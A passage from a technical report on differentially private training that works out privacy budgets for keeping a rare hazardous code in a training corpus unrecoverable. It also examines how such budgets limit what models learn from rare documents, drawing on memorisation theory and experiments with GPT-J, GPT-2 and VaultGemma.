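With one guess and one copy, the formula moves the baseline from −7.05 to −5.05, still far out in the tail of the bell curve. Each further copy adds another 2. The third copy brings it to −1.05, where probabilities are no longer small, and the fourth takes it past the centre. Finding the second and third copies of a code therefore matters more than modest changes to the noise.

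A mu of 2 is too loose to hide whether a document was in the training data, since it allows a detection rate of up to 37% at a 1% false alarm rate. But it still limits the chance of recovering an unpredictable code that appears in a single document to about 2 in 10 million.

Limits on information lead to a similar conclusion. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) measures the budget by rho, which for a Gaussian guarantee is mu squared divided by 2. Rho also limits how much information the model carries, on average, about one record. At a mu of 2, the limit is 2.9 of the code's 40 bits. Recovering the code with certainty would require all 40 bits, and therefore a mu of at least 7.4.

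For suitable data, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues proved that accurate reconstruction is impossible when rho is far below the number of independent dimensions in a record. In a private linear regression, a simple attack succeeded once rho was far above that number. These results may help explain the thresholds that Hayes and colleagues found. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and both numbers lie within the ranges of epsilon where their attacks began to work. The comparison is rough because neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so an image has fewer independent dimensions than pixel values.

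### From a tolerated risk to a budget

To choose mu, the laboratory can turn the Gaussian formula round:

μ ≤ Φ⁻¹(tolerated risk) − Φ⁻¹(baseline).

With 1,000 guesses, the baseline lies at −6.01. A tolerated risk of 1% lies at −2.33, so mu can be at most 3.68. The table gives the results for four levels of risk. The last column applies if the laboratory wants the limit to hold even when its search missed one copy of the code.

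| Tolerated risk for one code | Largest mu | Epsilon at delta = 0.00001 | Largest mu if there may be two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.68 | 21.8 | 1.84 |
| 0.1% | 2.92 | 16.1 | 1.46 |
| 0.01% | 2.29 | 11.8 | 1.14 |
| 1 in a million | 1.25 | 5.7 | 0.62 |

Reducing the risk from 1% to one in a million requires only about three times as much noise, because probabilities fall quickly in the tail of the bell curve. Allowing for a second copy doubles the noise required at every level of risk.

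These limits apply to a single code. If the corpus contains ten hazardous codes and the laboratory accepts a 1% chance that any of them leaks, it can allow each one a risk of 0.1%. This lowers the largest mu from 3.68 to 2.92, or to 1.46 if each code may have a second copy. Swanberg and colleagues treat several secrets more exactly by bounding the probability that an attacker recovers more than a given number of them. Their bound requires the secrets to be independent, so it would not cover two parameters that can be calculated from each other.

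The laboratory should use these values of mu for planning and check the final settings with a privacy accountant. The guarantee of DP-SGD is only approximately Gaussian, and a close overall fit may still be badly wrong at a probability of one in a billion. The accountant can supply many pairs of epsilon and delta for the same training run, and Che and colleagues show that each pair gives a valid limit:

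success ≤ δ + e^ε × baseline.

The laboratory can calculate this for many pairs of epsilon and delta and keep the lowest result. For an exactly Gaussian guarantee with a mu of 2 and an attacker with one guess, an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.00001 limit the chance of recovery to about one in 100,000, nearly all of which comes from delta. The same guarantee also satisfies an epsilon of 12.1 at a delta of 6 in 100 million, which lowers the limit to 2.2 in 10 million, as in the table of copies. The larger epsilon gives the better limit here because the baseline is so small.

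With 1,000 guesses, the first pair is nearly the best and gives 3 in 100,000, which agrees with the Gaussian formula. No single delta works best for every secret, so a report that states only one pair may not contain enough information to calculate the risk.

### The entropy rule

When delta is zero, Che and colleagues give a simpler test. The probability of recovery stays at or below a tolerated risk of up to 50% if

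min-entropy ≥ 1.44 × ε + log₂(m / tolerated risk),

where m is the number of guesses. The factor 1.44 converts epsilon into bits. The rule follows from the bound of Balle and colleagues: each unit of epsilon can multiply the attacker's chance by at most e, or 1.44 doublings, and each doubling uses up one bit of min-entropy.

For epsilon 8, 1,000 guesses and a tolerated risk of 1%, the first term is 11.5 bits and the second is 16.6 bits, so the secret needs at least 28.2 bits of min-entropy. A 40-bit code exceeds this by nearly 12 bits and would still pass at an epsilon of 16.2. Each extra copy at epsilon 8 adds 11.5 bits, so the code just meets the requirement for two copies (39.7 bits) but not for three (51.2 bits).

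The rule is exact when every possible value is equally likely, because for any secret with less min-entropy than the rule requires, some algorithm with the same epsilon would exceed the tolerated risk. A secret can fall short of the requirement and still be safe if some values are more likely than others.

A positive delta takes up part of the tolerated risk, so the formula must use the tolerated risk minus delta. With a delta of 0.00001 and a tolerated risk of 1%, the required min-entropy rises by about a thousandth of a bit. With a tolerated risk of 0.002%, twice delta, it rises by one bit. If the tolerated risk is no larger than delta, no amount of min-entropy is enough. To certify a risk of one in a million, the laboratory therefore needs a delta below one in a million.

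The rule can be much too strict for DP-SGD when the laboratory applies it to a single pair of epsilon and delta. For example, a mu of 3.68 corresponds to an epsilon of 21.8 at a delta of 0.00001. The rule would then require 48 bits and reject the 40-bit code, even though the Gaussian formula limits recovery to 1%. The rule is most useful as a quick check when only epsilon is known and delta is negligible.

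### When the budget cannot prevent recovery

The protection depends on the secret being hard to guess. If a hazardous document states a temperature that is equally likely to be any of twenty values, an attacker without the model has a 5% chance of guessing it in one try, and no privacy budget can lower that chance. With the model, it could rise to 26% at a mu of 1 and 64% at a mu of 2. Keeping it below 10% would require a mu of about 0.36, a tenth of the mu that keeps recovery of the random code below 1%.

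Swanberg and colleagues calculated how low epsilon must be for secrets that are more or less predictable. They kept delta at 0.00001 and required that the model close at most 5% of the gap between the attacker's baseline and certain success. For a random nine-digit code, an epsilon of 17.8 was low enough. Names in a collection of company emails required 2.37, because the surrounding text often gives them away. Nine-digit passwords chosen by people required 0.25, because a few, such as 123456789, are extremely common. These values are for the most predictable name and password, and less predictable ones would allow a larger epsilon.

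They also privately fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100 invented secrets, each of which was one of ten possible tokens, and tried to recover them from the finished model. At epsilon 10, the attack did far worse than the best possible attack on a simple Gaussian mechanism, especially when some tokens were more likely than others. The actual risk may be lower than the bound. But the attack used only the final model, and a better attack might narrow the gap, so the laboratory should not relax its budget because of this result.

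Successful guesses do not always mean that the privacy protection has failed. When Che and colleagues simulated an attack at epsilon 1 on the 2.5-bit secret described earlier, four guesses succeeded 41% of the time, compared with a baseline of 36% and a bound of 76%. A random 10-bit secret was recovered only about 1% of the time under the same guarantee. For the same reason, audits need secrets that are hard to guess.

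Even a random code becomes vulnerable if the attacker can test enough candidates. At a mu of 2, increasing the number of guesses from 1,000 to a billion raises the limit on the chance of recovery from 0.003% to 13%. If an attacker can check candidates automatically, for example by comparing them with a published fingerprint of the code, 1,000 guesses is far too low an assumption. With enough computing power, such an attacker could try all 1.1 trillion codes and would not need the model.

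An overestimate of the min-entropy has a similar effect. If the laboratory sets mu to 3.68 for a secret it estimates at 40 bits, but the secret has only 20, the limit with 1,000 guesses rises from 1% to 72%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could make a release look safer by choosing an unrealistically low baseline, and ask developers to justify their choice. For a real parameter, the estimates from the base model and from specialists therefore affect safety as directly as the noise does.

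Finally, limits on exact recovery may overlook harmful partial recovery. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, instead calculate the smallest average error any attacker could achieve, given the sampling rate, the noise and the natural variation in the data. They think limits on the probability of success suit secrets that are harmful only when recovered almost exactly, while average error is better suited to images, where even a blurred likeness can do harm. The laboratory's codes are harmful only when recovered almost exactly, but an approximate value for a real temperature might still be harmful.

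## How much of the rare capability that budget can allow

A budget that protects the 40-bit code may still let the model learn the calibration routine in the same document. The guarantee limits how often the model can get either one right, and that limit is higher when the right answer is easier to guess without the document. At a mu of 2, the model could answer a four-option question correctly up to 91% of the time when only one document contains the answer, while a 40-bit code in that document would stay almost unrecoverable. The more information the model needs from the document to learn a real technical skill, the more that skill resembles the code rather than the question.

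### The same ceiling for secrets and skills

Kulynych and colleagues prove that the formula limiting an attacker's success holds for any score between 0 and 1 that a tester could compute from a record and a trained model. The score could measure an attack, with 1 if the model reveals the code and 0 if it does not, or a capability, such as the share of exam questions about the calibration routine that the model gets right.

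For an attack, the baseline is the best that anyone could do by guessing. The same proof contains a version that suits skills better, in which the baseline is the average score of models trained without the record. For a Gaussian guarantee it becomes

average score with the record ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(average score without it) + μ).

The laboratory can estimate this baseline by training a few models without the document and giving them the exam. The inequality applies to averages over training runs, so a single model can exceed the bound by chance.

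The table shows the ceiling as answers get harder to guess. A mu of 3.68 is the largest that keeps an attacker with 1,000 guesses below a 1% chance of naming the code.

| Chance of a right answer without the record | Ceiling at mu = 1 | Ceiling at mu = 2 | Ceiling at mu = 3.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (yes or no) | 84% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 25% (four options) | 63% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 91% |
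| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 14% | 72% |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 1 in 1.1 trillion (the code) | 7 in 10 billion | 2.2 in 10 million | 0.04% |

At a mu of 2, one record can raise an average score by at most 68 percentage points, from 16% to 84%. Scores that start much lower or higher than 16% can't rise by as much.

The inequality also limits how much lower the average exam score could be without the document. If models trained at a mu of 1 average 99% on the exam, models trained without the document would average at least 91%, so most of the skill must come from somewhere else. The laboratory can conclude this without training a second set of models.

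Every training method with the same guarantee has the same limit on how far one record can raise the score above its baseline. A better optimiser may bring the model closer to that limit, and a stronger base model may start from a higher baseline, but neither changes the limit. If the harmless routine is as hard to guess as the code, no method can both guarantee that the code stays hidden at a given mu and reliably teach the routine from that one document.

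A ceiling is not a forecast, however. A real training run may leave the model far below it.

### Few bits and many bits

The guarantee also limits how much information the model carries about one record. At a mu of 2, the limit is 2.9 bits on average, as explained in the previous section. The answer to a four-option question fits within this limit because it takes two bits, but the code exceeds it at forty bits.

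Many technical skills lie between these extremes. Suppose the calibration routine has several independent steps, each with four equally plausible options, so that each step adds two bits. The table shows the most a model could learn from one document at a mu of 2. The average share of steps comes from dividing the 2.9 bits evenly among the steps, except for a one-step routine, where the 91% ceiling applies because it is lower.

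| Steps in the routine | Bits | Highest average share of steps right | Highest chance that all steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 91% | 91% |
| 5 | 10 | 68% | 14% |
| 10 | 20 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 40 | 46% | 2.2 in 10 million |

A routine with twenty such steps holds as much information as the code, and the model is just as unlikely to reproduce it in full. It could still get 46% of the steps right on average, compared with 25% by guessing. An experienced technician might benefit from a partly correct list of settings, but the list would be worthless if a single wrong step makes the routine fail. The same arithmetic applies to a hazardous procedure, so a laboratory that worries about partial recovery should not rely on the last column alone.

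The number of bits the model must learn from a document depends on what it has already learned. A description of a calibration method may run to several pages but add only 4.3 bits, if the base model has already learned twenty such methods and the only new information is which one the laboratory uses. At a mu of 2, the model's chance of choosing the right method could rise from 5% to 64%. If the method is new to the base model, the model has to learn every unpredictable detail from the document.

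A correction to common practice, such as calibrating an instrument after it has warmed up instead of before, therefore takes few bits to specify, like the answer to the four-option question, while a long list of arbitrary settings takes many, like the code. These counts are the minimum needed to express the skill, and a learner may need far more information.

### Why rare examples matter for accuracy

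Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a classifier, a model that assigns labels to examples, loses accuracy if it cannot memorise rare ones. His theory treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different species of bird. Its two main assumptions are that the frequency of each subpopulation is not known in advance, and that the learning algorithm cannot reliably predict a subpopulation's label until it has been trained on an example from it.

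In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Such an example may be an outlier from a subpopulation so rare that it will never appear again, or it may come from an unusual but recurring subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all data. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels of both.

Feldman calculates the cost of failing to do so:

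expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the data. If α denotes the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E an average over the possible frequencies, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common is a tenth as common as the first), about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that fits these single examples no better than chance has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

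Combining this result with the privacy ceiling gives a minimum loss in overall accuracy. Without its only example, a subpopulation's label is right 10% of the time, and the ceiling limits how much that example can raise this rate. The minimum loss is 6.3 points at a mu of 0.5, 4.9 points at a mu of 1, 1.9 points at a mu of 2, and less than 0.1 points at a mu of 3.68. In this model, hiding membership requires a budget strict enough to lose much of the rare knowledge, but protecting only a 40-bit code does not. Actual training may lose much more accuracy than these minimums.

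The argument fails when its assumptions do:

- **No subpopulations of intermediate rarity.** If every subpopulation is either common or far rarer than 1/n, an example that appears once is almost certainly an outlier. Feldman proves that ignoring such examples then costs almost nothing.
- **Predictable labels.** If the rest of the data already implies the right answer, the model does not need to memorise it.
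- **No generalisation from the example.** Memorising one example improves accuracy only if the model then treats other members of the subpopulation similarly. The theory requires this link, and the cost of not memorising shrinks as the link weakens.
- **Unreliable labels.** Memorising a doubtful label helps only to the extent that the label is more likely to be right than any alternative.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on samples of CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes. Each training image was in some samples but not others, so they could estimate how much including it changed the accuracy on each test image. Measuring these effects directly would have taken millions of training runs,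 because each image would have to be left out of many runs to average out the randomness of training.

Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, depended on such a training image, and 1,298 of those depended on only one. When they removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%, and this drop accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

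Average scores can therefore hide the loss of a rare capability. The model might score only two or three points lower on an exam covering the laboratory's whole field even if it had lost most of its knowledge of a few unusual procedures.

The experiment also shows roughly how much a single example usually contributes. More than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang selected were below 40 points, and most of the larger ones came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. A mu of about 1.05 permits a gain of 40 points, so the guarantee would allow most of these effects at a mu of 2, although private training might not achieve them. Image labels carry only a few bits, so the result provides little evidence about skills that require a long and precise answer.

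Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that research in this area often treats unusual but valid examples the same as errors. They want training methods that keep the valid examples and suppress the errors. A learner often cannot distinguish the two from a single example, but the laboratory's staff can read the document. Standard DP-SGD does not use their judgement, because it applies the same clipping and noise rules to every document.

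### When a simple answer takes thousands of bits to learn

Learning to answer a yes-or-no question about new cases can take thousands of bits of information, even though each answer is only one bit. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study this problem with a simple task in which a learner sees one or more examples from a hidden cluster and must then decide whether a new point belongs to the cluster or to the general background.

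Each example is a list of d numbers. Corresponding numbers in any two members of the cluster are only weakly correlated, but the resemblance adds up over thousands of numbers. If d = 10,000 and the correlation is 0.0465, a learner that stores one example in full can classify a new point correctly about 99% of the time. It does this by multiplying each stored number by the corresponding number in the new point and adding up the products.

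To reach this accuracy from a single example, any learner must memorise a great deal of it. The proof uses a strong data processing inequality, which limits how much can be learned about one thing from information about another that is only loosely related to it. Here, each bit the model stores about the training example provides at most 0.0465², or about 0.0022, bits about a new member of the cluster. Reaching 99% accuracy requires about 6.5 bits about the new member, and therefore about 3,000 bits about the training example. Roughly 2,900 of these are what Feldman and colleagues call excess memorisation, information about the particular example beyond what it reveals about the cluster.

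At a mu of 2, the model can carry at most 2.9 bits about the example, and the same inequality then limits accuracy to 52%. The general ceiling of 98% for a yes-or-no question is far too high for this task. A simple private method, which adds Gaussian noise to the example and compares new points with the result, reaches about 51.9%, close to the 52% limit.

With more examples from the cluster, the learner can identify the features they share and memorise less of each one. The examples' combined signal is also stronger relative to the noise. In this task, the memorisation requirement falls roughly as d/n, where n is now the number of examples from the cluster. If the private method sums the examples before adding noise, and each example still has a mu of 2, its accuracy rises as follows.

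| Examples from the cluster | Accuracy at mu = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 99% |

Other tasks need less memorisation as examples accumulate. Feldman and colleagues also analyse clusters whose members agree exactly on a small hidden set of yes-or-no features and vary randomly in the rest. For these clusters, the memorisation required falls by a factor of about four with each further example, because features that vary between examples cannot belong to the hidden set.

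A good representation of the data also reduces the requirement. If a pretrained model could summarise each example in 100 informative numbers with a correlation of 0.465, one example would again allow an accuracy of about 99% without privacy. At a mu of 2, the limit on accuracy would be 72% instead of 52%. A base model that already has a good representation of the laboratory's field may therefore need to memorise much less of a rare document than a model that has to learn which of the document's features matter.

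Feldman and colleagues argue that their task resembles part of what a language model does. Predicting the next token is a form of classification, and models tend to place texts with similar meanings close together, which produces clusters, many with only a few training examples. The mathematical results assume much tidier conditions, such as normally distributed clusters with randomly placed centres and weak similarity between members. Real documents in a cluster may be much more alike, in which case the bound requires little memorisation. The results therefore show that some simple skills cannot be learned under a budget that would permit their one-bit answers, but not how many real skills are of this kind.

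### The signal from one record in DP-SGD

How close a model comes to the ceiling also depends on how clearly a record's lesson stands out from the training noise. In the 10,000-step run, a document's total push of 100C against noise of 400C gave a ratio of 0.25. In general, a record takes part in about qT of the T steps, and its pushes add up to qTC if they all have length C and point the same way. The noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to σC√T, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

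qTC / (σC√T) = q√T / σ.

The learning rate scales the push and the noise equally, so it doesn't affect the ratio between them. This ratio is also roughly the run's mu, because a record's presence is easiest to detect when it pushes in a known direction. If k records all push in that direction, the ratio is k times as large, as with group privacy.

The estimate is an approximation that depends on several assumptions:

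- The record's gradient always reaches the clipping length and keeps its direction. In practice it usually shrinks as the model learns the record, and it turns as the weights change.
- The training process neither amplifies earlier pushes nor undoes them, and the learning rate stays constant.
- Other records do not push in the same direction or against it.
- The record takes part close to the expected number of times.
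- The noise multiplier is large, with a sigma of about 2 or more, if the ratio is to serve as an estimate of mu.

When sigma is small, the ratio can be far below mu. Kulynych and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with a q of about 0.004, using each example about three times. At a sigma of 0.57, the ratio is only 0.19, but the reported epsilon of 3.95 corresponds to a mu of about 0.9. At a sigma of 0.75, the ratio is 0.15 and the corresponding mu is about 0.38, a narrower but still large gap.

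The two numbers differ because the ratio measures a record's typical effect on the final weights, while the certified guarantee also covers unusual runs and an observer who sees every intermediate model. At low noise, a single step that includes the record can reveal a lot to that observer. The laboratory must therefore use the certified value to limit recovery, but the ratio may be the better guide to learning. If all the other assumptions held, a ratio of 0.19 could raise the accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 50% to about 58%, while a mu of 0.9 would allow 82%.

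The ratio also shows why rare lessons are hard to learn in short fine-tuning runs. If training passes over the data P times, then qT = P and the ratio equals √(qP)/σ. With three passes and batches that contain 1% of the corpus, this is 0.17/σ. Even with σ = 1, a lone record's total contribution is less than a fifth of the typical noise in its direction.

### Three sources of a rare capability

How a privacy budget affects a capability depends on where the capability comes from. The differences are easy to see in the 10,000-step run, where mu is roughly 0.25.

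**The capability rests on one record.** If only the hazardous document explains the calibration routine, a model that would otherwise guess among four options could answer correctly at most 34% of the time, so this run would teach it almost nothing. Relaxing the guarantee to a mu of 2 would raise that maximum to 91%, while the chance of recovering the code with 1,000 guesses would still be at most 3 in 100,000. The laboratory therefore has good reason not to make the budget stricter than its limit on recovery requires. The looser budget may not help much if the routine consists of twenty unpredictable steps or if the model must learn a subtle pattern from this one example.

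**Private training works best when many records share the capability but each holds a different secret**, because repetition then strengthens the skill without making any secret easier to extract. For example, eight documents might describe the same routine, each with its own code. If their lessons align, their combined mu is eight times 0.25, which raises the ceiling on accuracy for the four-option question from 34% to 91%. Twelve documents would raise it to 99%. Each code still appears in only one document, so an attacker with 1,000 guesses has at most about a 4 in a billion chance of naming any particular code.

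The advantage depends on the codes being unrelated. If the eight documents contain the same code, or if an attacker can calculate one code from another, the model can learn the secret along with the skill. The same is true of a dangerous method that all eight documents explain. Real documents are less alike than this calculation assumes, so the model may need many more than eight to learn the skill.

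**If the base model already has the capability**, fine-tuning may only need to teach it when to use the skill or how to present the answer. The model can learn this from thousands of ordinary documents, and the hazardous document may contribute nothing essential. If models trained without that document already answer 70% of the questions correctly, private training on the full corpus could preserve most of that performance even with strong noise. Adding the document could raise the score to at most 78% at a mu of 0.25, or 99% at a mu of 2.

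Prompting the base model may not show whether a capability belongs in this category, because the model may need to learn the laboratory's vocabulary and formats through fine-tuning before it can use what it knows. A better test is to train a model on the rest of the corpus and check whether it has the capability. The laboratory should run the same test for a real hazardous parameter, since fine-tuning on harmless documents could also help the model state a dangerous fact it learned during pretraining. In that case, the baseline guess probability would be higher than the base model's answers suggest, and the budget would have to be stricter.

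## Measured losses on rare data and the settings that change them

A privacy guarantee of mu = 2 allows a model to learn a short answer from a single document, but in experiments models trained with DP-SGD have usually learned much less than that. The loss is greatest for facts that are new to the base model and appear in few records. Larger batches and a better base model can reduce this loss, but several other adjustments have so far improved only average scores.

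### Unequal losses in classifiers

Accuracy under DP-SGD tends to fall most for small groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a gender classifier on photographs with DP-SGD. It was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than for a classifier trained without privacy. They found similar effects in sentiment analysis and other image tasks, and attributed them to clipping and noise, which do the most harm to groups that are small or hard to classify.

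Group size does not fully determine the loss. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that in one test, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on an underrepresented one. On two census datasets, however, the minority group did not always lose more. The difference may also depend on the model, the privacy mechanism and the complexity of each group's data.

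Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed mathematically why models trained with differential privacy do worse on rare patterns. In their analysis, each example contains a feature shared by its whole class and a part specific to that example. A handwritten 7, for instance, has the usual two strokes and perhaps an unusual flourish. The specific parts follow a pattern that differs between classes, so a small neural network can use them to classify examples whose shared feature is weak, but it has to memorise them to do so.

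Clipping and noise obstruct this memorisation in different ways. Clipping multiplies an example's contribution by roughly

C / (strength of the shared feature + strength of the specific part),

so the contribution shrinks most when the specific part is strong. Noise disturbs the shared feature in only one direction, but the specific part extends over many dimensions and picks up noise in all of them. In the bound on test error, this damage grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The bound on training loss also contains a term that remains however long training lasts, and this term is larger for classes with fewer examples.

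These are upper limits, so a higher limit for rare examples does not prove that the model makes more mistakes on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran experiments at an epsilon of 8. On artificial data, an ordinarily trained model learned the shared features and memorised the specific parts about equally well, while a privately trained model largely failed to memorise the specific parts. The private model was still almost perfectly accurate when the shared feature was strong, but its accuracy dropped when that feature was weak, even if the specific parts differed clearly between classes.

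They repeated the comparison on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. To find unusual test images, they measured how much each image added to the variation within its class. Networks trained without differential privacy were about equally accurate on the most typical and most unusual images, while those trained with it were clearly less accurate on the unusual ones. However, the networks started from random weights, so they lacked the knowledge that a pretrained language model brings to fine-tuning.

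### New facts in GPT-J

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) examines how private training affects a language model's knowledge of facts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and no training data from after 2020, on Wikipedia articles created later. The articles included 231 on science and 124 on AI topics, such as the chatbot DeepSeek.

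Older texts in the original model's training data could have covered many of the scientific concepts, but most of the AI products did not exist before 2020. The team chose AI articles that mention one another's subjects so that some facts would appear in several records. They added 20,000 other Wikipedia articles because DP-SGD needs large batches, and trained with LoRA and a batch size of 4,096. The paper describes the privacy unit as a 512-token sequence in one place and a whole document in another.

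After training, the team had the model write each article from its title. A second language model split the text into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The factual score is the percentage of claims that the Wikipedia article supports.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-J | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned without the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 | not reported |
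| Private fine-tuning, epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| Private fine-tuning, epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points over the original model. Private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points at epsilon 16 and lowered it by 1.3 points at epsilon 8.

The second row gives a fairer baseline, because that model was trained to write Wikipedia articles but never saw the new ones. Compared with it, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.4 points on AI topics, while private fine-tuning gained 3.5 at epsilon 16 and 1.3 at epsilon 8. The averages are uncertain by about four points either way, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning was statistically significant in every comparison except one of the two tests at epsilon 16 on AI topics.

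The last column covers 250 articles from GPT-J's original training data that the team left out of fine-tuning. All the scores in it are within about a point of one another, so a laboratory can expect private fine-tuning to preserve most of what its base model already knows, even if it adds few new facts.

Five graduate students checked claims about 30 of the AI topics by hand. For topics on which both models had scored at least 50%, the students found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model trained at epsilon 16. On the lower-scoring topics, the figures were 19% and 9%. These gaps are wider than those in the automatic scores, although the students and the automatic checker often disagreed about which claims the source supported.

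The private models often invented details instead of leaving them out. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, they repeatedly described a video game with weapons and enemies. The ordinary model correctly described AlphaEvolve as an AI model but was wrong about its purpose. If private training fails to teach the laboratory's calibration routine, the model may give staff a plausible but wrong one.

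Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words. More of the most likely words changed on new topics than on older ones, where they stayed largely the same. A much simpler model, which predicted each word from the previous one, also produced more false statements as the team added noise to its word counts.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal these errors. Lower perplexity is usually better, and the private model often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary model's, even though its factual scores were lower. The laboratory therefore needs to test the rare capability directly.

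The privacy guarantee explains part of the loss. With about 20,000 records, an epsilon of 8 corresponds to a mu of roughly 1.7, and an epsilon of 16 to roughly 2.9. This limits the model to about two bits of information about each record at epsilon 8 and about six bits at epsilon 16. A Wikipedia article contains many facts that a reader could not guess, so no method with either guarantee could teach a model most of them from that article alone. The general formula by itself would allow an average factual score of nearly 90% at epsilon 8, far above the 31.6% the model achieved.

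### Facts repeated up to 900 times

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must occur before a private model learns it. They invented 30 facts about fictional countries, such as their capitals and currencies, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs (passes over the data). Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch, with five facts at each frequency. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

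Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it learned none, even though the most frequent facts appeared 900 times over the whole run.

The paper gives conflicting thresholds for an epsilon of 1,311. In one passage, the pretrained model needed 30 repetitions per epoch. In another, it needed seven, while a copy with random starting weights needed 30. The second account is more specific, and the first may have resulted from confusing the two models. The result at an epsilon of 13 does not depend on which account is right.

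That result is far below what the privacy guarantee allows in theory. The frequencies add up to 580 training sentences per epoch, and the epsilon applies to one sentence. For a dataset of this size, an epsilon of 13 corresponds to a mu of about 3. By group privacy, 60 copies of a fact have a combined mu of 180, which is too large to set any practical limit. A private algorithm designed to store these facts could have learned them almost perfectly.

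DP-SGD is much less efficient because it adds noise to every trainable weight. The team kept the embeddings of the smallest GPT-2 fixed, which left about 85 million trainable weights. With sigma at 0.7, which gave an epsilon of 13, the noise in each step had a total length of about 6,500C, while a typical batch of 64 sentences could contribute at most 64C. The noise was only 0.7C in the direction that would teach one fact, but the noise in all the other directions still disturbed the network that has to use the fact.

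The signal-to-noise ratio from the previous section leaves out this disturbance. The optimiser, AdamW, may have made it worse because it rescales the update to each weight. Even when a gradient is almost entirely noise, AdamW can move the weights by nearly the full learning rate. The team tuned the learning rate but did not test whether these effects explain the failure.

The experiment is too small to establish how many documents the laboratory needs. It used five facts per frequency, an old and small model, and batches of 64 records, while private training normally uses batches of a thousand or more. The 50% threshold also hides partial learning, since a model that raised the probability of a right answer from one in a million to 10% would still have failed. The experiment still shows that a generous privacy budget and many repetitions may not be enough if training is inefficient.

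### VaultGemma

Google applied differential privacy throughout the pretraining of *VaultGemma*, a one-billion-weight model, with an epsilon of 2 and far more data and computing power.

VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorisation with about a million samples from across its training data. It reproduced none of the continuations, either exactly or with up to 10% edits, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some. Most of the samples were probably ordinary passages that occur only a few times. Noor and colleagues found that repeated secrets are much easier to recover, so this test provides little evidence about text with many copies.

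Private pretraining greatly reduced factual knowledge. The first three rows of the table give factual scores from Ramesh and colleagues, and the remaining rows give benchmark results from VaultGemma's developers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| AI articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Older Wikipedia articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
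| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

VaultGemma came within about three points of Gemma 3 on questions about social situations but answered less than a third as many TriviaQA questions correctly. Common sense about social situations recurs throughout a large corpus, while the answer to a trivia question may appear in only a few places.

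The science articles show how much knowledge VaultGemma failed to retain. It scored about the same as GPT-2 on them, although VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles and GPT-2 dates from 2019, before any of them existed.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of privacy, because no ordinary model matches VaultGemma in both training data and size. Gemma 3 was trained on a different mixture of data. Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture and scored 50.3 on the science articles, but it differs in size, with two billion weights.

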